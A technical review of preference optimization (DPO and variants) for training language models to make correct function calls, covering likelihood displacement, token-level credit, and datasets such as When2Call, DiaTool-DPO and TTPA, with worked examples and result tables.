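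The loss permits erosion, but training would not produce it if each logit at this position could move freely. Every step would raise the logit of " France", lower that of " Texas" by the same amount and leave the other logits unchanged. To first order, a step of size $\delta$ changes the log-probability of " France" by $\delta(1 - p_w + p_l)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. This change is always positive. By the time the probability of " Texas" had dropped to 0.10, that of " France" would have reached 0.72.

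Real logits can't move freely, because the model computes them all from the same weights. In the last layer, the model condenses the text so far into one hidden vector, and each token's logit is the product of that vector and the token's own vector. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a single prompt and single-token answers, the chosen token can't become less likely if the hidden vector stays fixed. When the hidden vector moves, it moves in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and any other token whose vector points that way also gains.

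A toy example with two-dimensional vectors reproduces the erosion example. Suppose " France" has the vector (2, 0), " Texas" has (2, −1), and " Ontario", the only other candidate, has (1, 0.75). Subtracting the " Texas" vector from the " France" vector gives (0, 1). Moving the hidden vector by 1.15 in that direction leaves the logit of " France" unchanged, lowers the logit of " Texas" by 1.15 and raises the logit of " Ontario" by about 0.86.

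| | Before training | Logits move freely | Only the hidden vector moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| " France" | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| " Texas" | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| " Ontario" | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.605 | 0.637 |

The vectors for " France" and " Texas" are nearly alike here, so the direction that separates them has little to do with " France" itself. Plausible wrong values make good hard negatives because they often resemble the right one, but that resemblance also makes this kind of erosion a particular risk.

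### Interference between contexts

The model also uses the same weights in every context, so tokens after the point where the two calls diverge can lose probability. Suppose the model gives `3` a probability of 0.98 after " France" and 0.90 after " Texas". The chosen call pushes the logit of `3` up with strength 0.02, and the rejected call pushes it down with strength 0.10. If the two contexts were so similar that their logits moved together, the net push would be −0.08, and the correct token would become less likely in both.

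Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove a theorem about chosen and rejected outputs that differ in one token in the middle. They assume that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the chosen token than after the rejected one. Under a simplified model, one DPO step then raises the probability of the chosen token, lowers the probability of every token after it in the chosen output, and leaves the probabilities of earlier tokens unchanged. The longer the shared ending, the more the probability of the whole chosen output can fall.

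In one experiment, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more likely when the two answers were "Positive." and "Negative." It became less likely when both answers ended with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement.", and its probability fell more when the shared ending was longer.

The theorem's assumption fits some function calls better than others. Three days is as reasonable for Texas as for France, so the two probabilities of `3` should be close and the net push small. But suppose the schema also has a `country` parameter, and someone builds the rejected call by changing only the city, so that "Paris, Texas" appears with the country "FR". The model may give "FR" a probability of 0.99 after the French city and 0.30 after the Texan one, and the net push against "FR" could be as strong as −0.69.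 Changing every field that depends on the wrong value would avoid this.

Other pairs in the dataset can also lower the probability of a chosen token. A request for the weather in Paris, Texas leads to a pair where " Texas" is chosen and " France" rejected, after almost the same text. Razin and colleagues show that such contradicting examples can have this effect, and that even pairs about different answers sometimes do. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely. With many pairs, the gradients interfered with each other, which the paper suggests may be why probabilities fall.

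### What experiments on likelihood displacement found

Razin and colleagues call it *likelihood displacement* when the log-probability of chosen outputs falls while the loss also falls. It occurred even when they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. They tested three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating the training for ten prompts. At its lowest point, the chosen token's average probability had dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

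In the Llama case, the tokens that gained the most probability were variants such as "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call this kind of shift benign because the meaning stays the same. In a function call, however, changing the capitalization or spacing of a value can be an error, as with "usd" and "USD". They also say that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct. The same is usually true of function calls.

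Displacement can change a model's behavior as well as its probabilities. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For most prompts, both answers were refusals, with one marked as better. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Surface similarity between the two outputs in a pair is an unreliable predictor of displacement. Pal and colleagues had linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few token changes turn one output into the other. In two general-purpose preference datasets, Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement, while a score based on the model's hidden vectors did. Those datasets consist of free-form answers, so the result doesn't show that one-token edits in function calls are safe. In the refusal experiment, training on only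 the 5% of pairs that their score rated most distinct prevented the damage. In a function-calling dataset, the same filter could remove many of the hard negatives that the dataset is meant to provide.

*From r to Q*, a 2024 paper by Rafailov and three colleagues, argues that falling likelihoods are to be expected. If you sample outputs from the reference model and average the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, the result is negative whenever the two models differ and zero otherwise. The correct token can still gain probability. In the free-logit column of the table above, the average is about −0.29 even though " France" rises from 0.40 to 0.72. The argument is stronger when the reference model has been trained to imitate only the chosen outputs, as is common practice, because the average is then mostly over outputs like them. Even so, the user is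 worse off when a correct call loses probability to calls outside the answer key.

### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024 called DPO-Positive. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, and with $h_\theta(y_w)$ again standing for the change in the chosen output's log-probability since the start of training, the loss for one pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta m - \lambda \max(0,\, -h_\theta(y_w))\big)$$

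where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty. While the chosen output is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. In the erosion example $h_\theta(y_w)$ is −0.105. With $\lambda = 5$ the loss would rise from 0.693 to about 0.92 instead of falling to 0.637, so training would steer away from that outcome.

Yuan and colleagues compared losses on a dataset of Reddit summaries. DPO made both the chosen and the rejected summaries less likely. DPO-Positive and other losses with a term that supports the chosen output made the chosen summaries more likely.

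Higher likelihood doesn't guarantee better outputs, though. In Fodeh and colleagues' tests on extracting relations from scientific text, DPO-Positive scored 51.8 against DPO's 49.8 with one 14-billion-parameter model, and 52.8 against 54.5 with a 70-billion-parameter one. (The scores are F1, which combines how many of the extracted relations are right with how many of the right ones the model found.)

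The penalty also depends only on the probability of the whole output. If the probability of " France" falls from 0.40 to 0.36 while that of the `3` after it rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the probability of the whole output rises slightly, so the penalty stays at zero. Preventing drops in the probability of individual tokens requires a term that acts on each token, such as the one in TAB-PO.

### Cutting the pair at the first divergence

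A more direct way to aim the label is to throw away everything after the first divergence. Let $c$ be the text that the two calls share, $a$ the chosen call's next token and $b$ the rejected call's. Treat $c$ followed by $a$ as the chosen output and $c$ followed by $b$ as the rejected one. The terms for $c$ cancel in the margin, as they do in the gradient, and the DPO loss becomes

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cut}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x, c)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x, c)}\right]\right)$$

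Both tokens' probabilities come from the same softmax, so $\ln(\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)/\pi_\theta(b \mid x, c))$ equals the difference between their logits, $z_a - z_b$. The loss therefore trains only the difference between the logits of " France" and " Texas" after `"city": "Paris,`.

This removes dilution by later tokens. The loss no longer penalizes `"days": 3` for appearing in a bad call, and the margin grows only if the model's relative preference for " France" over " Texas" does. The cut also turns a label on a whole call into a label on a token, which is valid only if the calls first diverge at the mistake. If the rejected call also lists `days` before `city`, the cut pair trains the model to prefer an arbitrary key order instead of correcting the city.

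Cutting gives up some lessons even when the location is right:

- If the rejected call also asks for five days, the pair says nothing about that second mistake.
- The chosen call's remaining arguments and closing braces get no support, so the model has to know them already from SFT.
- A divergence at a function name teaches which function to pick, but nothing about filling in its arguments.

The cut doesn't prevent erosion either. It removes interference from the rest of the same pair, but the logits still depend on the same hidden vector, and other pairs still change the shared weights. Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one-token answers, which are effectively cut pairs with nothing before the cut. The DPO-Positive penalty would work better on cut pairs than on whole calls, provided $h_\theta$ covers only the token $a$, because gains on other tokens could then no longer offset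 a drop in the probability of $a$.

Similar losses exist for reasoning tasks. Step-DPO, as Dutulescu and colleagues describe it, finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts a right and a wrong continuation of the correct steps before it. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes searching for pivotal tokens, which sharply change the chance of reaching a correct answer, and building DPO pairs from them. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives nearly the same loss as above, with a corrected span in place of a single token, but trains with an SFT-style loss and leaves the comparison to future work. Finding the error takes the most work in reasoning tasks, but a reference answer and a parser can often find it in a function call.

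### The case that DPO already assigns credit

*From r to Q* offers the main argument against all this machinery. It holds that DPO, trained only on whole outputs, already learns how much each token contributed. The derivation treats the text so far as a state $s$ and the next token as an action $a$ that leads to a new state $s'$. Each token earns a reward $r(s, a)$, and a judge prefers one output to another according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sums of these rewards. The best possible model $\pi^*$ then satisfies

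$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of a state: the reward still to come from there, net of the penalty for departing from the reference model. The right-hand side measures how much the token improves or worsens the prospects. Added up over a whole output, the values in the middle cancel. The value at the end is zero, and the value at the start is the same for both outputs because they answer the same prompt. What remains is the ordinary DPO loss.

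In the weather call, suppose a correct call earns a reward of 1 when it ends and any other call earns 0, $\beta = 1$, and the model always gets the rest of the call right. The best model then raises the probability of " France" from 0.40 to 0.64, and lowers " Texas" from 0.35 to 0.21 and " Ontario" from 0.25 to 0.15. After " Texas", no later token can make the call correct, so the best model leaves all the later probabilities unchanged, including those of the tokens in `"days": 3`. The gradient of a single pair does change the probabilities of those tokens, but a sufficiently rich set of comparisons would reverse the change.

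The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. *From r to Q* trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, then edited a summary of a post about a salary negotiation, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token log-ratios $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ were low on the false details and changed little elsewhere. The paper calls this result qualitative and says larger studies are needed. Detecting a planted error in finished text is also easier than avoiding the error while writing.

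DPO adds up the token rewards with equal weight, but the rewards themselves can differ greatly in size, as they do in the weather example. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is therefore wrong to conclude from the equal weights that DPO treats every token as equally important.

The data are a bigger obstacle. The theorem assumes a model that fits the preferences perfectly and outputs that run to their end, so it doesn't cover cut pairs. *From r to Q* states that the training data determine how close the learned credit comes to the true credit, and *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), which builds on the same idea, makes a similar point about data quality. One pair constrains only the sum of the credit across tokens, so a margin of 1.15 fits the label equally well whether it comes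 from " France" and " Texas" or from the `3` that follows them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that the loss doesn't explicitly push the model towards a good response that is missing from the comparisons.

Training on many pairs can help separate the wrong tokens from the correct ones. If `"days": 3` appears in both chosen and rejected calls while wrong cities appear only in rejected ones, the increases and decreases in the number's probability tend to cancel, while the decreases for the wrong cities add up. Comparing two calls that both wrongly name Paris, Texas, one for three days and one for five, would isolate the number, but a dataset that pairs every wrong call with a fully correct one never includes that comparison.

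## How are whole-response preference pairs built for function calls, and do they help?

What a model can learn from a label on a whole call depends on which two outputs are in the pair. Researchers produce the rejected output in four main ways, which differ in how closely it resembles the chosen one.

| Recipe | Rejected output on the weather request | Where the two outputs first differ |
|---|---|---|
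| Edit a correct call | The correct call with " Texas" in place of " France" | At the edit |
| Sample the model and check what it writes | A wrong call that the model itself wrote | At the model's mistake, or earlier if it also reordered the keys |
| Pair branches of a search | A step that led nowhere, such as calling a news function | Often at the function name |
| Pair whole dialogues | A conversation in which the model asks for a city the user has already given | Usually at the start of the model's first reply |

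### Editing a correct call

Editing correct calls takes the least work. A program damages a correct call and labels the original as chosen. In When2Call, the dataset on when to call functions, Ross and colleagues remove required parameters, change argument values to wrong ones, or drop some of the calls when the correct response has several. On the weather request, the first edit would delete `days` and the second would produce our Texas call. The third needs a request that requires several calls, such as one for the weather in both Paris and Rome, where it would delete the call for Rome.

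Because the two calls differ by a single edit, the label on the whole call also locates the error. If they differed in $k$ fields, the label would show only that at least one of those fields is wrong, leaving $2^k - 1$ possible sets of wrong fields, or seven for three fields. The tokens after the edit still dilute the gradient somewhat.

The edit has to introduce a mistake the model might make. Suppose the model gives " France" and " Texas" similarly high probabilities after "Paris,", but the program writes "Paris, Ohio" into the rejected call. If each logit could change independently, a training step of size $\delta$ would raise the logit of " France" by $\delta$ and lower that of " Ohio" by $\delta$. The gap between " France" and " Texas" would grow by $\delta$. If the rejected call contained " Texas" instead, the same step would widen that gap by $2\delta$.

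A model can also learn an unintended rule from the edits. Two of When2Call's three edits shorten the rejected call, and the third has no consistent effect on length. A model could fit many of these pairs by learning to write more arguments and more calls, whether or not the user wants them. Adding some rejected calls with an unneeded argument would prevent this.

### When2Call: choosing a kind of response

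Edited calls make up only half of When2Call's preference data. The other half concerns the decision to call a function at all, and distinguishes four kinds of response:

- answering directly in text
- calling a function
- asking the user for missing information
- saying that the available functions can't answer the question

Ross and colleagues started from existing questions with known correct calls and used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to turn each into three questions. The first is the original, which the model should respond to with the correct call. The second leaves out a required value, so the model should ask for it. The third is on a related subject that the function doesn't cover, so the model should say it can't answer. Every question in the dataset needs a function, so any answer given without one is made up. Mixtral also wrote the wrong kinds of response to each question.

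A preference pair consists of the correct response and a response of a randomly picked wrong kind. If a user asks for the weather without naming a city, the chosen response is a follow-up question asking for the city, and the rejected one might be a call with an invented city, a made-up forecast or a claim that no function can help. These pairs usually diverge at the first token, so they mainly train the model to pick the right kind of response and do little to teach it how to write a call. Ross and colleagues mixed these pairs with the edited calls in a 1:1 ratio to keep the models from forgetting how to write calls.

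When2Call trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways. The baseline used SFT on existing function-calling data. The second version added When2Call's correct responses to the SFT data. The third trained the baseline further on the preference pairs, using reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a set gap between the two outputs' rewards instead of widening the gap indefinitely.

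| Model and training | When2Call score (F1) | Calls a function when none is provided | BFCL: correct calls | BFCL: abstains when no function fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline SFT | 29.7 | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, SFT with When2Call | 48.1 | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, baseline plus RPO | 51.0 | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, baseline SFT | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, SFT with When2Call | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
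| 8B, baseline plus RPO | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

SFT and preference training on this data both made the models much better at choosing which kind of response to give. SFT also made them too cautious, and they wrote fewer correct calls. Preference training avoided part of this loss in the 4B model and all of it in the 8B model. Compared with the baseline, though, the 4B model still lost 3.9 points on correct calls and the 8B model gained only 0.3, even though half the pairs contrasted a correct call with a damaged one.

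The When2Call score in the table comes from a multiple-choice test, where the model's answer is the prewritten response to which it assigns the highest probability. When the models wrote their own responses to 300 questions and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, RPO's lead over SFT grew from about 3 points to 15.7 for the 4B model and 9.0 for the 8B model. Some of that lead may come from the data, because the SFT set had equal numbers of the three correct kinds of response, while the preference set was larger and contained more calls.

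AWS's *Improve your agent’s tool-calling accuracy with SFT and DPO on Amazon SageMaker* repeats the experiment on three other small models, using ordinary DPO after SFT. Qwen3-1.7B gained the most, rising from 41.6% to 60.4% with SFT and to 71.1% with DPO. DPO added 9.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 5.9 for Qwen3-0.6B. Despite the title, these figures are When2Call's multiple-choice accuracy, which measures whether a model chooses the right kind of response, not whether its arguments are right. No run replaced DPO with more SFT for comparison.

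### Sampling the model's own mistakes

Writing a program that edits calls requires guessing which mistakes a model makes, and sampling avoids this. The model answers a request several times, a checker compares the answers with a reference, and the wrong ones become rejected outputs. TTPA varies individual tokens to obtain wrong calls, while *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses complete calls that the model wrote and filters them strictly. In its function-calling experiment, a rejected call has to parse, fit the schema and name the right function, so that its only errors are wrong argument values, which no mask on the output can prevent.

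The method's other idea is to use each mistake twice. The Texas call is wrong for a user who wants the weather in France, but it would be right for one who wants it in Texas. A larger model therefore writes a second request that the wrong call answers correctly. Under that request, the labels swap:

$$x_{\text{France}}:\; y_{\text{France}} \succ y_{\text{Texas}} \qquad\qquad x_{\text{Texas}}:\; y_{\text{Texas}} \succ y_{\text{France}}$$

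The larger model also checks both labels, and training uses ordinary DPO. The reverse pair is meant to teach the model that " Texas" is wrong for this request, not in general.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 342 ordinary pairs, with and without 51 reverse pairs. They tested both versions on single calls and on τ-bench and τ²-bench, benchmarks in which the model handles simulated customer-service conversations.

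| Test | Before training | Ordinary pairs only | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General function calling, F1 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| General function calling, schema accuracy | 67.8% | 68.2% | 68.8% |
| τ-bench, tasks completed | 49.7% | 40.0% | 47.9% |
| τ²-bench, tasks completed | 34.2% | 35.7% | 37.2% |

The gains on single calls are small. On a separate set of held-out requests, the share of fully correct calls was 86.0% with ordinary pairs and 86.9% with reverse pairs added. The drop on τ-bench is larger than any of these gains, and the reverse pairs recovered most of it. Scores on parts of these benchmarks are noisy. For example, τ-bench's airline section has only 50 tasks, and the number completed went from 18 (36%) to 13 (26%) with ordinary pairs and to 21 (42%) with reverse pairs.

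Reverse pairs helped more outside function calling. Wang and colleagues' main experiment used instructions such as "answer in two bullet points" and tested models on prompts for which the formerly rejected response was the better one. The model trained only on ordinary pairs ranked the two responses correctly in 6.8% of cases, and adding reverse pairs raised this to 62.3%. Duplicating ordinary pairs to match the amount of data had no effect. In the function-calling experiment, the model trained only on ordinary pairs was already correct in 75.9% of cases, and reverse pairs raised this to 82.4%. A likely reason for the higher starting figure is that the request names the right value, which the model can copy.

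Reverse pairs also deliberately create the kind of contradicting examples that Razin and colleagues showed can lower the probability of chosen outputs. In the instruction experiment, however, the chosen responses stayed more likely than under the reference model when training included reverse pairs, but had become less likely by step 100 with ordinary pairs alone.

### Pairing branches of a search

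When a task needs several calls, a search can supply both the preferred and the rejected response. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, used ToolBench, which contains over 16,000 real functions and recordings of ChatGPT trying to solve tasks with them. ChatGPT makes a call, reads the result and continues. If it gets stuck, it returns to an earlier point and tries something else, so each recording is a tree. Earlier training on ToolBench had used only the successful path through each tree.

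Suppose a user asks about the weather at their next meeting. The search first calls a news function, abandons that attempt after two more calls, and returns to the start. It then looks up the calendar and gets the forecast. A *path-wise* pair contrasts the whole successful attempt with the whole failed one. A *step-wise* pair contrasts only the two calls where the attempts diverge, and the calendar lookup is preferred to the news lookup. Both calls follow the same history, so the label applies to one decision.

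Chen and colleagues chose step-wise pairs and extracted 69,393 of them. When ChatGPT returned to a fork, its prompt listed the earlier attempts and asked for something different, so they removed those hints from the data. They argued that whole paths would teach a model only to tell good endings from bad ones, and that a model which chooses one call at a time should learn from choices between single calls. Their main experiments don't test this argument because they don't include a model trained on path-wise pairs.

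Step-wise labels can still mark the wrong call as rejected. The rejected call is the first one on a failed branch, but the mistake may have come several calls later. If the model had looked up the right calendar entry and then misread it, training on the pair would penalize the correct lookup.

The resulting model, TP-LLaMA, is LLaMA-2-7B trained with SFT on successful paths and then with DPO on 8,202 of the pairs. DPO raised the average pass rate from 0.53 to 0.65 and cut the number of search steps from 32.1 to 22.6. Three other base models showed similar gains. An attempt passes if it ends with a final answer within 200 actions and the answer contains no phrases such as "sorry", so a model can raise its pass rate by giving up less often, without making better calls. When ChatGPT compared the models' solutions with reference solutions, the win rate rose less, from 0.61 to 0.65. These results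 are good evidence that training on the pairs reduced pointless exploration, but weaker evidence that it made the calls more accurate.

### Pairing whole dialogues

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, attach the label to an entire conversation. They describe a conversation as a path through five states:

1. Nothing has happened yet.
2. The model knows which function to use but lacks required values.
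3. It has the function and all the values.
4. It has made the call and is waiting for the result.
5. It has the result and can answer.

A request with all the necessary values should follow the path 1→3→4→5. If values are missing, the conversation should pass through state 2 one or more times while the model asks for them. If no function fits, the model should decline and stay in state 1.

The rejected half of each pair is a conversation that takes the wrong path for its request. If the request lacks a city, the conversation goes straight to state 3, with a city the model has invented. If the request is complete, the conversation stops unnecessarily in state 2 or the model declines to help. Jung and colleagues built the conversations from existing dialogues. They had ChatGPT remove values from the requests and write the follow-up questions, and they deleted functions to create requests that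 the model should decline. This produced 16,794 pairs, but the model declines in the chosen conversation in only 1,129 of them.

Ordinary DPO would add up the log-probabilities of all the model's replies, giving longer conversations more terms. Conversations in which the model asks for missing values are usually longer than the rejected ones, and conversations in which it declines are shorter. DiaTool-DPO corrects for this with a weighted average over turns. Let $h^c_t$ be the change since the start of training in the log-probability of the model's reply at turn $t$ of the chosen conversation, $h^r_t$ the same for the rejected one, and $T_c$ and $T_r$ their numbers of turns. The loss for one pair is

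$$\ell = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_c-1} w(t,T_c)\,h^c_t - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_r-1} w(t,T_r)\,h^r_t - \rho\right)$$

with weights

$$w(t,T) = \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}\left(1-\gamma^{T-s}\right)}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights fall from turn to turn, and $\rho$ is an extra gap that the chosen conversation has to achieve. The user's words and the function's results don't enter the loss. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the replies in a three-turn conversation have weights of about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24, and a single reply has a weight of 1. The first reply counts most because a mistake there spoils what follows. Within a reply, all tokens have the same weight.

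Jung and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a Korean benchmark. The scores below are shares of correct responses.

| Training | Makes the right call | Asks for missing values | Declines when no function fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen conversations | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.913 |
| SFT, then DPO without the weights and the gap | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
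| SFT, then full DiaTool-DPO | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0.914 | 0.972 | 1.000 |

In the second row, more SFT on the same good conversations taught the model to ask for missing values but nearly halved its rate of correct calls. DPO also used the rejected conversations, including those with needless questions, and taught the model to ask without this drop. This is the best evidence here that rejected outputs add something that correct examples can't.

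The paper's abstract reports 94.8% for gathering information and 91% for declining calls. These are percentages of GPT-4o's scores, not accuracies, and the scores in the table give 94.3% for the first. The abstract's improvements of 44% and 9.6% are relative improvements over SFT, and the table gives 10.5% for the second. The numbers are less precise than they look. All the scores for gathering information are multiples of 1/36 and all those for declining are multiples of 1/23, so the tests must have about 36 and 23 examples. The full method's gain over SFT in declining is then two more correct answers out of 23.

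The results come from single runs, and a second 8-billion-parameter model, Kakao's own, became worse at declining after the same training. Correct calls hardly changed in either model. Conversations diverge at the model's first reply, so training on pairs of first replies might have much of the same effect with fewer resources. The study's ablations don't test this.

### What it costs to teach a model to decline

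Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, used DPO to correct a model that called functions too readily. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning to reason before using tools, which raised its reward on a set of tool-use tasks from 0.22 to 0.45 but also made it invent or misuse functions more often. Its hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% when it had no functions, and from 54.7% to 100% when it had only an irrelevant one.

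In the preference pairs, when the necessary function is missing, the model says so in the chosen response and makes up a function and its output in the rejected one. When the function is available, the model calls it in the chosen response and refuses to help in the rejected one. After DPO, the two hallucination rates fell to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the model still hallucinated more than the original. Its reward on tool-use tasks also fell to 0.34, a loss of about half of what it had gained from reinforcement learning. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to use unavailable tools barely changed anything.

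Reducing hallucination doesn't always make a model less useful. When2Call's 8B model cut its rate of calling nonexistent functions from 19% to 1.2% with no loss of correct calls on BFCL. Yin and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is unavoidable, but one DPO run on one model can't establish that. The preference pairs may explain the different results. Yin and colleagues' pairs contrast a correct call only with a refusal, which encourages the model to call but doesn't show it how to call well, whereas half of When2Call's pairs contrast a correct call with a damaged one. The starting models and tests also differ, so only an experiment that adds damaged calls to Yin and colleagues' data could show whether the pairs are responsible.

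### What fine-tuning services accept

Commercial services offer DPO to developers who don't want to run their own training. A record for the weather request, in the format described in Together AI's *Function-calling fine-tuning*, looks like this, with the request and schema shortened to dots:

```
{
  "input": {"messages": [...], "tools": [...]},
  "preferred_output": [{"role": "assistant", "tool_calls": [
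    {"id": "call_1", "type": "function", "function": {
      "name": "get_weather",
      "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Paris, France\", \"days\": 3}"}}]}],
  "non_preferred_output": [{"role": "assistant", "tool_calls": [
    {"id": "call_2", "type": "function", "function": {
      "name": "get_weather",
      "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Paris, Texas\", \"days\": 3}"}}]}]
}
```

The format labels only whole responses, as `preferred_output` or `non_preferred_output`, so it can't mark " Texas" as the mistake. To focus training on that token, a developer can only make the two calls identical everywhere else. In the service's own example, the rejected output is an apology, so training on the pair teaches the model to make a call but not which values to put in it.

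Together AI requires each output to contain exactly one message from the model, which rules out pairs of whole dialogues like those in DiaTool-DPO. The service also doesn't accept data that is already tokenized. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* describes a similar record with two completions, each a single turn with its own score. Developers who want to label individual tokens, or weight tokens unequally in the loss, therefore have to run their own training code on an open-weight model.

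OpenAI's service uses the same three top-level fields as Together AI's. OpenAI's DPO guide recommends the method for summaries and for tone and style, but does not mention function calls. The company is closing its fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it excluded existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models listed for DPO, will stop working on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI retires the base models.

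## How are token-level preference pairs built for function calls, and do they help?

TTPA (Huang et al., November 2025) searches for rejected calls at the positions where the model gives different tokens similar probabilities. No other published method for function calls seems to build its preference pairs this way.

### From tool calls back to a request

TTPA also has an unusual way of producing the requests. Most synthetic datasets start with a request and then have a model solve it. Huang and colleagues object that some of these requests have no solution and that others give away the function's name or arguments. They work in the opposite direction:

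1. GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini reads a list of functions, invents a scenario with some constraints, and selects functions that suit it. In the paper's example, one person is planning a holiday in Málaga, Spain, from 17 to 20 October 2024.
2. The same generator calls the functions one at a time. It looks up Málaga's location number, then passes that number to a hotel search.
3. From the results it writes an answer, here a list of five hotels sorted by price.
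4. Finally it writes a request that this answer would satisfy.

This produced 3,895 tasks, with an average of 5.56 calls per task.

Huang and colleagues' claim that every request has a valid solution is too strong. Working backwards produces the calls before the request, but a reader may not be able to recover them from the request. The hotel search includes `"adults": 1` and `"rooms": 1`, while the finished request mentions only the city, the dates, the number of hotels and the sorting. In the last step, the generator is also prompted to write the request as if the calls had worked, even when they failed.

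### Sampling where the model is undecided

Next, the model to be trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempts each step of a task, given the earlier calls and their results. TTPA's sampling rule allows any token whose probability is within the threshold $\epsilon$ of the most likely token's. The number of candidate calls depends on how many tokens fall within that threshold.

Pairs of tokens with nearly equal probabilities make good training targets because a small change reverses their ranking. If " Texas" has a probability of 0.45 and " France" has 0.41, their logits differ by $\ln(0.45/0.41) \approx 0.09$, and training only has to close that gap.

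If " Texas" had probability 0.90 and " France" 0.05, the log-probability gap would be 2.89, and the rule would exclude " France". TTPA therefore can't correct a mistake the model makes with confidence unless the correct call in the pair comes from another source.

Confident mistakes seem to be the minority. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that right argument values had a higher token log-probability than wrong ones in about 91% of comparisons. But log-probability worked badly for selecting training data. Adding the model-written examples with the highest log-probability lowered the average share of exactly correct calls to 44.2%, from 51.6% with the labelled examples alone. TTPA avoids this problem because it uses probabilities only to find candidates, then checks them against a reference call.

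The rule has a second weakness in free text, where many tokens are about equally likely. Suppose a call includes an email subject line, and the most likely first token has a probability of 0.09. With a threshold of 0.1, every token in the vocabulary passes. TTPA limits the problem by taking its candidates from the top-ranked tokens, but several of those may begin good subject lines that would count as wrong because they differ from the reference.

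Huang and colleagues don't report the value of $\epsilon$, how many tokens they changed at a time, or how the model continued after a change. The tasks contain about 21,700 calls and yielded 8,550 pairs, so if the model attempted every call, well over half produced no pair.

### Scoring the hotel search

TTPA scores each candidate by comparing it with the reference call. A candidate that doesn't parse gets 0. For the others, the published weights give

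$$F = \frac{3\,\delta_{\text{name}} + 3\,\delta_{\text{required}} + \delta_{\text{valid}} + 2\,\delta_{\text{type}} + 2\,\delta_{\text{value}}}{11}$$

The five terms measure whether the function name is right, whether all required parameters are present, whether every parameter name is valid, the share of arguments with the right type, and the share with the right value. Each term is 1 when there is no error of its kind. The paper's formula omits the division by 11, the sum of the weights, but its printed scores run from 0 to 1, so the division is needed.

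For the first step of the hotel task, the correct call is `search_hotel_location` with the single argument `"question": "Malaga, Spain"`. The paper lists five candidates and their scores, and the third column below shows the formula's result for each.

| Candidate | Points out of 11 | Score from the formula | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Value "New York" | 9 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
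| Parameter name `questions` | 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Function name `search_hotel` | 8 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Missing closing brace | – | 0 | 0 |

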